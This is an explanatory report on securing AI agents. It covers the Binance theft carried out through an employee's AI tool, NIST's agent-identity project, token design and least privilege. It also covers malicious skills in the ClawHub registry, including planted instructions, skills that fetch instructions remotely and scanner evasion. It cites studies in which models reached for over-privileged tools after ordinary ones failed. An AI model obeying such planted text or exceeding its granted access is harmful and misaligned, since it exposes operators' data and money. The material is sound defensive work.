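Their next target was a software engineer looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), someone posing as a project director messaged the engineer in September. Several interviews followed, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then asked the engineer to download a coding test, which the engineer did on a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

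On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, one belonging to the wallet engineer from June and the other to a software engineer who also worked on the wallets. On the June engineer's computer they found what the report calls a "container deployment permission token", which lets its holder start new programs, packaged as containers, on a company's servers.

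Nine days later, the attackers logged in to the wallet software engineer's computer and used the June engineer's credentials to deploy a container. They ran a script against the wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers out of Binance's wallets. The preparation that day took less than three hours. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent the attackers 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Other wallets lost bitcoin as well as about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP.

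The attackers apparently never obtained a private key, the secret number that proves control of a wallet. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that any had leaked. The attackers did not need a key because the signing service, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, authorised the transfers for them.

Outside estimates of the loss are close to Binance's own. The analysis company TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Binance promised to cover the losses from an emergency fund and company money. It said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North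 Korea denied it.

### The AI tool and the deployment token

According to the timeline in Constantin's article, the AI tool helped the attackers get into two computers, and they used stolen credentials to reach the signing service. The article's opening sentence, which describes the attackers using the tool to take control of the wallets, is less exact.

None of these accounts explains how the tool gave the attackers control of a colleague's computer. The tool may have had permission to run commands on employees' machines, or the attackers may have used it to send a file that colleagues trusted. The attackers had taken over an employee's computer and used a tool that the employee could use, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a model made a mistake or obeyed a planted instruction.

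The accounts don't describe the deployment token as a leftover either. Binance said it had changed all the related credentials in June, so it either issued the token afterwards, perhaps for the engineer's daily work, or missed it in the clean-up. If Binance missed it, the attackers still had a credential they could use after the first intrusion was discovered.

However old the token was, it was on a laptop when the attackers arrived, and the engineer's credentials still worked on the day of the theft. They also worked from a colleague's computer, so Binance evidently did not tie them to the engineer's own machine. That restriction would have hindered the attackers only slightly, because they had taken over the engineer's machine too.

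### Loosened permissions and the outside reviews

On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive He Yi said the exchange would tighten employees' access to sensitive information because it had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) does not connect those permissions with the theft or identify them, so it is unclear whether they included the AI tool's access to other computers.

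Under the new rules, employees will see only the information their jobs require. Binance is also adding sandboxes to company devices and will rehearse social-engineering attacks with outside specialists. It has kept its departments separate under a "zero-trust" framework since a breach in 2019, so the changes partly restore a rule it already had.

Binance had already rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and had revoked engineers' credentials and tokens. Rebuilding the access controls suggests that Binance may have thought they were too loose.

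In late November, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that Binance had hired the security companies Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures. While those reviews were pending, the public account of the intrusion came almost entirely from Binance. It left open what the AI tool could do, when Binance had issued the deployment token, and why a newly deployed program could get transfers signed. The reviewers may also be able to establish whether the permissions He Yi mentioned contributed to the theft.

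### What would have stopped the theft

The most useful single restriction would have been separating permission to deploy a program from permission to use the signing service. The attackers could still have started their container, but the service would have refused its requests. Some engineers need to deploy programs that move money, and Binance could require a second person to approve those deployments. The approver would have to work outside the small wallet team, because the attackers controlled two of its members' computers.

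An AI tool limited to the job-seeking engineer's permissions would have blocked the route the attackers took on 20 October, because it should not have been able to open a wallet engineer's computer. But the attackers had reached a wallet engineer in June without the tool, and they were patient enough to spend months on another attempt. A restriction at the signing service would have applied however they got in.

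Short-lived tokens would have helped less at Binance than at PocketOS. The PocketOS agent came across a token that nobody was using, which would have been useless to it if the token had expired. The Binance attackers had access to the wallet engineers' computers for nine days and could have waited for someone to request a new token.

In June, Binance changed its credentials after an intrusion, as standard advice recommends. This removed the attackers' access, but they still knew whom to target next. Security software missed the malware in September. Staff training has limits too. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year, but the attackers needed only one success. An approval prompt on a hijacked computer would have helped little, because the intruder could have approved it.

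Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends tighter control over what employees can download and run on work computers. That might have stopped both the tampered Homebrew and the fake coding test. He also admits that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work, since much of what developers do is install and run unfamiliar code.

A delay before irreversible actions would have protected PocketOS more reliably than Binance. Nobody at PocketOS wanted the data deleted, so a two-day delay would have been plenty. At Binance, a delay would have helped only if someone had spotted the transfers before it ran out, and the attackers had good reason to make them look ordinary. Railway could also reverse a deletion because it owned the backups. Binance depended on other companies to freeze the coins once they had left its wallets. By 3 November, about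 $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, less than half of the total.

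## NIST's project on giving agents their own identities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is studying how companies can give each agent its own account, so that the agent does not have to use an employee's login or, as at PocketOS, a token left over from another job. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. The centre builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides for copying them. It has not published one for agents yet, but most of the parts already exist, because companies have long had to identify programs as well as people.

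### The concept paper and its 600 responses

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. Their questions cover identification (which agent is asking), authentication (how it proves its identity) and authorisation (whether it may do what it asks). They ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how a company should issue and cancel the agent's keys, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them. They also ask how to keep audit logs that nobody can secretly alter. The hardest question is probably how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

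The project covers agents that a company runs on its own systems, such as office assistants, security agents and coding agents. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They may also leave personal agents for later, so someone running OpenClaw at home is not the first audience.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. Several companies have published or described their responses. SpruceID (2026) wants every agent to have a unique identifier, issued together with a list of what the agent can do. The password-manager company 1Password argued that agent identity is a set of separate problems (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). These companies sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in agents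 having identities, but companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security took a similar view. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

NIST staff drew on the comments for *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August about bad habits that agents are reviving. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents permanent keys and leave the keys in plain text in settings files and logs. Companies grant agents broad access because it is quicker, and let them run under an employee's local account.

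In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The centre had released a summary of the comments and replaced the fixed deadline with rolling feedback. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The centre still has to write a project description and find collaborators before it can build anything, so the practice guide it has in mind is some way off.

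On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on a related subject, protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to people's tokens as much as to agents'. An operator who wants to act now can use them and the older standards that the concept paper lists.

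### An account with a named owner

A dedicated identity is an account that only one agent uses. The operator creates it in the company's identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins, and records what the agent is for and which person is responsible for it. That person approves changes to the agent's permissions and decides what to do if something goes wrong. In guidance released in May, CISA and its partner agencies also called for a distinct identity for each agent, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

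If three agents and an employee share one token, the service's log shows the same name for all of them, and nobody can tell afterwards which one deleted a record. Cancelling the token also stops all four, so people have a reason to delay cancelling it. Separate accounts solve both problems, but they don't limit access by themselves, since an operator can give a dedicated account administrator rights.

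### Scopes and short-lived tokens

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. Most people have seen it when an app requests access to their calendar. The program requests access from an authorisation server and lists the scopes, or permissions, it wants. Once the account's owner or an administrator agrees, the server issues a token with those scopes, an expiry time and often the name of the service that should accept it. The service checks these details whenever the program presents the token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also relies on OAuth, so many operators have used it when connecting an agent to an MCP server.

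A token can only be as narrow as the service allows, and PocketOS seems to have had no ordinary way to get one that covered only domains. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. If the service supports it, a program can request exactly the access it needs, such as one customer's tickets, instead of choosing from a short list of scopes.

Suppose a thief copies an administrator's 90-day token on the day a company issues it. Unless somebody notices, the thief can read, change and delete anything in the account until the token expires. A 15-minute token that can only read one customer's tickets would limit the thief to reading those tickets for at most 15 minutes. The first token lasts 8,640 times as long, but the difference in scope probably matters more because software works quickly, as when PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds. A short lifetime also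 gives little protection against an intruder who stays on the machine, as at Binance.

Ordinary tokens work for whoever holds them. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key that stays with the agent software. The software signs every request with the key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the key.

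### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Agents often work on somebody's behalf. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that one agent may act for several people during a single task and pass some of the work to other agents. If it uses each person's login, the log shows those people doing things they never saw. Token exchange, also part of the OAuth family, avoids this in four steps:

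1. The employee logs in and receives a token in the employee's own name.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorisation server together with a token of its own.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for this employee. It then issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service, which records both names.

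The server can limit the new token to what the employee and the agent are both allowed to do. An employee who cannot open the personnel database then can't reach it through an agent that has access. This addresses the confused deputy problem in Hardy's original sense. But a carelessly configured server can issue a token as broad as the employee's own, or leave out the agent's name.

Token exchange does not solve prompt injection. If an agent follows an instruction that a customer hid in a ticket, the token still names the employee and the agent, and it has no field for the customer.

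### Proving which program is asking

The agent in the second step already had its own token. If it got that token by reading a password from a file, the operator has only moved the leftover-credential problem to that file.

With workload identity, an agent doesn't need a stored password. The usual standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Booth and colleagues list it together with SPIRE, a program that implements it. An administrator registers a description of the agent, such as the container image it starts from and the system account that runs it. When the agent requests an identity, SPIRE checks these facts with the operating system or cloud platform. If they match, SPIRE issues a cryptographic document with the agent's name, often valid for about an hour, and replaces it before it expires. The agent can then present this document to the authorisation server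 to get its tokens.

SPIFFE can confirm that the right program is running, but not that it is behaving well. An agent that has followed a planted instruction still runs from the registered image and gets its identity document. The method also works less well on an employee's laptop, where the agent may run under the same account as the employee's other programs. NIST recommends putting such local agents in a sandbox.

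### Keeping the secret away from the model

If an access token is in the model's input, the model may repeat it in a reply, a log entry or a request to the wrong address. An operator can prevent this by placing a proxy between the agent and the service. The agent sends its request to the proxy without the token. The proxy checks the destination and the action against the operator's rules, fetches the token from a vault (an encrypted store for credentials), adds it to the request and sends it on. The proxy then returns the service's answer, which is all the model sees.

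Project Navi, which also replied to the concept paper, proposes a strict version for coding agents. The agent runs in one container without special privileges. A second container, the broker, allows or denies each action, and a third carries out the actions that need privileges.

A proxy can prevent theft of the secret but not its misuse, because a manipulated agent can still send any request the rules allow. A proxy with a powerful key and loose rules would be another confused deputy. An attacker who takes over the proxy may get every secret it can fetch, so the proxy needs better protection than the agent does. The agent must also have no way to bypass the proxy, such as a token left in a file like the one at PocketOS.

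### Microsoft's and AWS's advice

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have both turned these mechanisms into advice for operators. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents*, published on 16 July 2026, is mostly about how a company organises the work. Each agent gets its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The operator defines roles around small pieces of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and keeps reading separate from making changes. Actions such as deleting or exporting data need extra approval.

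Microsoft's researchers describe how permissions grow when nobody does this. A team gives an agent read access because its first job only involves reading. Later, someone wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants write access, usually more than the job needs, and never reviews it.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* reads more like a configuration guide. It recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, with permissions limited to what the task requires. The operator also sets a permission boundary, a maximum that still applies if someone later edits the agent's own permissions. Conditions can also restrict the agent to certain networks, regions or times of day. If the agent works for a user, that user's permissions should limit it as well.

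Microsoft and AWS give similar answers to the concept paper's question of whether an agent's identity should be permanent or temporary. The agent keeps one identity throughout its life, and its permissions expire. Both companies also recommend raising an agent's access only for the operation that needs it. Microsoft gives no figure for how long a token should last, and AWS's page has no instruction to name an owner, so an operator would benefit from reading both.

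AWS also suggests deriving an agent's permissions from a log of what it has used, and reviewing them every quarter. This is practical and much better than guessing, but if the agent read records it did not need during the logged period, the new permissions will include them. A person still has to compare the permissions with the agent's purpose.

### The support agent's credentials in full

The support company could reasonably start by giving its agent an account called support-drafter, owned by the head of customer support, with a second manager as deputy. The account's written purpose would be to read tickets and draft replies, and never to send, delete or export anything.

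| Credential | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity document | Proving that the program is support-drafter | 1 hour, renewed automatically |
| Read token | Reading the open ticket and the same customer's earlier tickets | 15 minutes |
| Draft token | Saving a draft reply to the open ticket | 15 minutes |
| Billing token, issued only when needed | Reading the same customer's latest invoice | 5 minutes |
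| Help-desk key, held in the vault | Reading all tickets and saving drafts | 30 days |

The agent never receives an employee's login, so it cannot send mail. It also never receives the help-desk key, which the company needs only if its help-desk service can't limit a token to one customer. In that case, the agent's short-lived tokens work only at a proxy. The proxy checks each request against the customer number in the token before adding the key.

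The ticketing software has to supply that customer number. If the model supplied it, a planted instruction could cause the model to request another customer's tickets, and the authorisation server would issue a valid token for them.

No employee has asked for anything when a new ticket arrives, so the agent works under its own name. If an employee then asks it to check an invoice, token exchange produces a billing token that names them both. Part of the log for one ticket might look like this:

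| Time | Agent | On behalf of | Action | Permission used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | support-drafter | – | Read ticket 8213 | Read, customer 4471 | Allowed |
| 10:02:14 | support-drafter | – | Read six earlier tickets | Read, customer 4471 | Allowed |
| 10:02:31 | support-drafter | – | Read tickets of customer 5120 | Read, customer 4471 | Refused |
| 10:02:50 | support-drafter | – | Save draft on ticket 8213 | Draft, ticket 8213 | Allowed |
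| 10:06:02 | support-drafter | M. Ortiz | Read latest invoice | Billing, customer 4471 | Allowed |
| 10:08:40 | – | M. Ortiz | Send reply | Employee's own login | Allowed |

Microsoft recommends similar fields, plus a reference number that links all the entries for one task. It warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless for an investigation. The entry at 10:02:31 deserves attention because the model may have misread a number, or the ticket may contain a planted instruction. The refusal prevented any harm, and an alert on refusals would prompt the owner to read the ticket.

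If the owner suspects an attack, they first disable support-drafter in the identity provider so that it can't obtain new tokens. Existing tokens could still work for up to 15 minutes, so the owner also blocks the account at the proxy. Parkinson and colleagues point out that requests already under way may still finish. If there is any sign that someone reached the proxy, the owner replaces the help-desk key. The owner then uses the reference numbers to find and check the affected drafts. Employees can go on answering tickets by hand, because none of them shares the account. Microsoft advises practising all this in advance.

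### Which tools agents choose

All this work might be less necessary if models left spare permissions unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested this with eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. For each task the model had six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any of the six could do the job alone. In one task, the model had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks.

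The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. They recorded a failure whenever a model used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the models less careful. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A person whose usual program keeps failing might do the same, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. But temporary errors are common in real systems, and a model that starts with an ordinary tool may still switch to a powerful one after two failures.

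Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce failures. One small model's failure rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to follow least privilege worked much better, though Qwen3-8B still failed on 27.0% of tasks.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran the same tasks and found that labelling each tool with its privilege helped, while labelling it with only its response time did not. But with most models, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The labels would also have to come from someone the operator trusts, since the author of a malicious package could label it harmless.

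*FORTIS* (2026), a separate test of agents using skills, found similar behavior without any attacker. Models chose a more powerful tool because it had an optional feature that the permitted tool lacked. This evidence suggests that the safest course is for operators not to give an agent a powerful tool they know it won't need.

### When the agent's needs change during a task

The operator often does not know in advance what access an agent will need, because the agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs another file or service. This is the main objection to least privilege for agents, and it also appears in the concept paper.

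One reply is to narrow the agent's permissions while it works. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a system called Progent does this automatically and widens them again only with approval. The other is temporary elevation, in which the agent normally has few permissions and gets others briefly when it needs them. Microsoft and AWS recommend this. SpruceID adds that a request for more permissions should make sense on its own, so that the approver does not have to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

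Parkinson and colleagues combine these ideas in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. The agent can borrow extra permissions from a set that its owner has approved in advance. In their example, it can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. Each loan uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. A loan uses more of the budget if the permission is more powerful or if the agent is closer to having the lethal trifecta of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally.

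Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

(total weight of borrowed permissions) × 1 / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of the trifecta that would be present. A coding agent that handles public bug reports already has untrusted content, so *p* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. Reading the public project's code therefore costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a way to publish, raising *p* to 2/3 and the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The system refuses any request that would complete the trifecta, however large the remaining budget.

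In a short simulation, an agent repairing a failed build read the code for six minutes, borrowed write access for another six and then returned both permissions. It used 93 of the 600 units in its budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another run, an agent following a planted instruction gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran short, but the system blocked its attempts to publish anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate their rules and do not claim that real models would behave this way.

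The proposal would also block some legitimate work. An agent that has read both private code and untrusted text can't publish for the rest of the session, even after giving up its read access, because the private code may still be in the model's input. A programmer who wants the agent to move private code into a public project needs an exception from the owner. A budget that is too small makes the agent useless, and a manipulated agent could use up the whole budget, which would stop the real work. Nobody has yet measured how often these problems would occur with real tasks.

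Agents that can request temporary elevation will also probably make some requests because of errors that a second attempt would fix. In the tests with faulty tools, models turned to more powerful tools for this reason. AWS warns operators not to widen permissions after an access error without first finding out whether the agent should have been attempting the action. That check takes a person's time, and people approve many such requests without much thought.

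### Harm within the permitted scope

Even if every control on the support agent works, a customer can hide an instruction in a ticket telling the agent to promise a full refund, and the agent may put that promise in its draft. Its scope lets it write drafts, whether or not what they say is true. Someone who has broken into a customer's email account could also write in and ask for the home address in an earlier ticket, which the agent is allowed to read because it belongs to the same customer. In both cases the company depends on the employee who reads the draft to catch the problem.

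Narrow permissions can also add up. If the agent handles 300 tickets a day with a new token for each, it will read the details of thousands of customers in a month without a refused request. An agent that keeps notes between tickets could gather those details in one place, so the company should clear its memory after each ticket. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Microsoft describes the same danger across services, warning that access to mail, files, tickets and code may each look harmless but together let an agent do things that nobody approved as a whole.

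A reader commented under NIST's August post that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Parkinson and colleagues accept that this is true of their own proposal, which limits how much an agent can reach and for how long, because private data can leak in seconds. They suggest that operators either forbid actions that nobody can undo or require approval each time. At the support company, nobody can undo a reply once the agent sends it, and the same would be true of a refund if the company ever let the agent issue one.

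## Malicious skills in the ClawHub registry

A package added to an agent can usually use any credentials the operator has given that agent. OpenClaw's users get many of their skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. In early 2026, anyone with a file of instructions and an account more than a week old could publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). On 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills were malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had audited the whole registry with the help of an OpenClaw agent and then checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

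### What the skills pretended to be

The attackers copied popular kinds of skills. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 automatic updaters and 17 skills advertised as connecting an agent to Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names easily confused with ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb".

The 335 skills worked in nearly the same way. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed malware as a program the skill needed. The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, the keys programmers use to log in to servers, and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows malware recorded keystrokes and came in a password-protected archive that virus scanners could not open.

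The other six skills used different methods. Two searched a prediction market as promised, but a backdoor in the middle of the working code ran with every search. A weather skill sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address. That file would have exposed little if the agent's keys had been in a vault. Atomic Stealer was worse, because it took everything it could find on the computer, including passwords the agent never used.

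### The registry's response and the latest counts

Within days, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to the security company Secure Blink. ClawHub then began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus programs, and with its own tool, ClawScan. ClawScan uses a language model to weigh the scanners' results and the publisher's record, and rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills rated malicious. In June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose scanner SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive access.

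The early counts rose quickly. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. The totals are hard to reconcile, and Koi and Antiy may have counted deleted or republished copies differently.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest count, 627 confirmed malicious skills among 66,157 collected from ClawHub on 20 April. Two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills. On 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, gives the registry's own ClawScan verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31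 May: 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) and the rest clean.

The new screening missed some attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the old fake prerequisite to deliver Mac malware, and ClawHub had marked one of these "Pass". A third hid its malicious text in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, so scanners would skip it as too large. The last two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency for a new token, which the skill's operator could buy before they did. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

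### Why a skill is harder to review than a program

A skill's manual needs as much scrutiny as its code because an agent carries out the manual's instructions. A reviewer of ordinary software looks for harm in the code and can treat the manual as background.

Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to save the finished file and then always run a backup script, which uploads every edited presentation to a stranger's server. Neither part is alarming alone, because the instructions look like sensible housekeeping and many legitimate scripts upload files. Two rule-based scanners classified the skill as harmless. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of the harmful elements in the malicious skills it examined were in the written instructions and only 8.5% were in executable code.

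A malicious skill may also contain nothing harmful when somebody reviews it. A single line can tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the address's owner can change them at any time. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test in June in which a security firm placed a harmless-looking skill in popular marketplaces, then changed the text behind its link after the skill had passed every check. Some well-known skills fetch instructions this way by design. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, regularly downloaded new instructions, which would have let Moltbook's operator redirect the agents of 1.5 million users.

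A few malicious skills attack the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve of these among 703 malicious skills collected from real attacks. One rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told the agent to spread the change to other agents.

### Weak skills and malicious skills

Survey estimates of the share of skills with problems range from a fraction of one percent to more than a third, largely because some surveys count skills with weaknesses and others count malicious skills. A skill has a weakness if an attacker could exploit it, for instance because it prints a password in plain text. It is malicious if its author meant to do harm.

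| Survey | Skills examined | Flagged by software | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two registries, December 2025 | 26.1% | Not tested |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two registries, January 2026 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub, February 2026 | 36.8%, or 13.4% counting only critical issues | At least 76 (1.9%) |
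| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000 from seven registries | 0.4% | 400 (0.27%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub, April 2026 | 3.7% | 627 (0.95%) |

The first two surveys are the clearest to compare because they drew on the same registries about a month apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to look for 14 risky patterns. Their tool could not distinguish malice from carelessness, so the 26.1% of skills it flagged includes both. To find only the malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials and watched what each did. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 that behaved suspiciously. The share of skills they confirmed as malicious is about 160 times smaller than the share flagged in the first survey.

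Their 0.16% is a minimum because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and most of the unconfirmed skills they sampled afterwards contained triggers that had not gone off in that time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk also did not have time to check by hand everything their scanner flagged.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious, which suggests that most alarms concern software that isn't malicious. However, the sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked project to compare, and a careful attacker could write an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill.

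Even security companies sometimes blur the distinction between skills with a critical issue and skills confirmed as malicious. Snyk's guide *Your AI "Skills" Are the New Agentic Attack Surface* puts the share of skills with malicious elements at up to 15%. That is close to the share with a critical issue in Snyk's own survey, and about eight times the share its researchers confirmed as malicious.

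### What a registry's audit page contains

ClawHub's page for *Policy Engine*, a plugin that restricts which tools an agent can use, shows differing results from automated scanners. All 66 antivirus programs at VirusTotal rated the plugin clean, but SkillSpector reported ten findings, four of them high severity.

Some of the findings matter to anyone installing the plugin for protection. A bypass setting turns off all its rules, and if the plugin hits an error, it lets the agent's action go ahead. But two of the high-severity findings, with confidence scores of 96% and 99%, quote a destructive command that is only sample input in the plugin's own tests. The summary at the top reports no hidden or deceptive behaviour and advises operators to let only administrators use the bypass setting.

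The plugin therefore seems flawed but not malicious. An operator who checked only the antivirus result would miss the flaws, and one who judged the plugin by the number of high-severity findings might reject it for the wrong reason.

Scanners also disagree because they examine different things. Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal, static analysis (which searches files for risky patterns) and SkillSpector all three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. A "suspicious" rating often means a skill has broad access or leaves something out of its description. ClawHub gave that rating to a television remote-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer because the skill could also accept commands through channels barely mentioned in its description.

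### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 2% are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged skills, or 27%, are malicious, because harmless skills are so much more common. A skill that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious, compared with 2% for one picked at random, but 20 malicious skills still pass. If only 0.2% of all skills were malicious, the same scanner would flag 517 skills, and only 18 of them would be malicious.

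Zhao and colleagues' scanner shows the same effect with real skills. About 80% of its alarms were correct on a test set where half the skills were malicious, but only 25% were correct on ClawHub.

Most scanners are less accurate than the one in the example. Guo and colleagues tried 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and tested themselves, and on 4,000 popular harmless ones, and none matched both of the example's rates. The best overall, Sentry's scanner with a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 23% of the harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged almost no harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones. It did far better on skills from real attacks, which came mostly from a few large campaigns.

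Attackers still get past several scanners at once. In November 2026, researchers at AIR Security found fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one of them was still listed on another registry, skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

### Reviewing a skill before first use

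If the support company wants a skill that translates its agent's draft replies, someone other than the agent should review the skill before anyone enables it.

1. Identify the publisher. Check the exact spelling of the name, the age of the account, and whether the developer's own website links to the skill. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reported on packages with official-looking publisher names. Download counts are weak evidence because attackers can inflate them.
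2. Read the instructions and scripts in full, including comments and unusually large files. Reject a skill that needs a program from an unknown site, a password-protected archive or a command pasted into a terminal. Look for text that tells the agent to hide something from the user, change its own settings or ignore earlier instructions.
3. Compare the access it requests with its purpose. A translation skill needs the text of the draft. It doesn't need the help-desk token, the customer's earlier tickets or permission to run other programs.
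4. List every network address it contacts and what it sends there. The translation service should be the only one. If the skill fetches instructions from a web address, reject it or save a reviewed copy of the text and remove the link.
5. Test it in a sandbox with throwaway credentials and invented tickets. Record its network traffic and compare it with the list. Run it several times over several days, because some skills wait before doing harm.
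6. Record the approved version, with a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if any file changes), the reviewer's name, the date and the permitted addresses. Install only that copy, since a good package can later turn bad.

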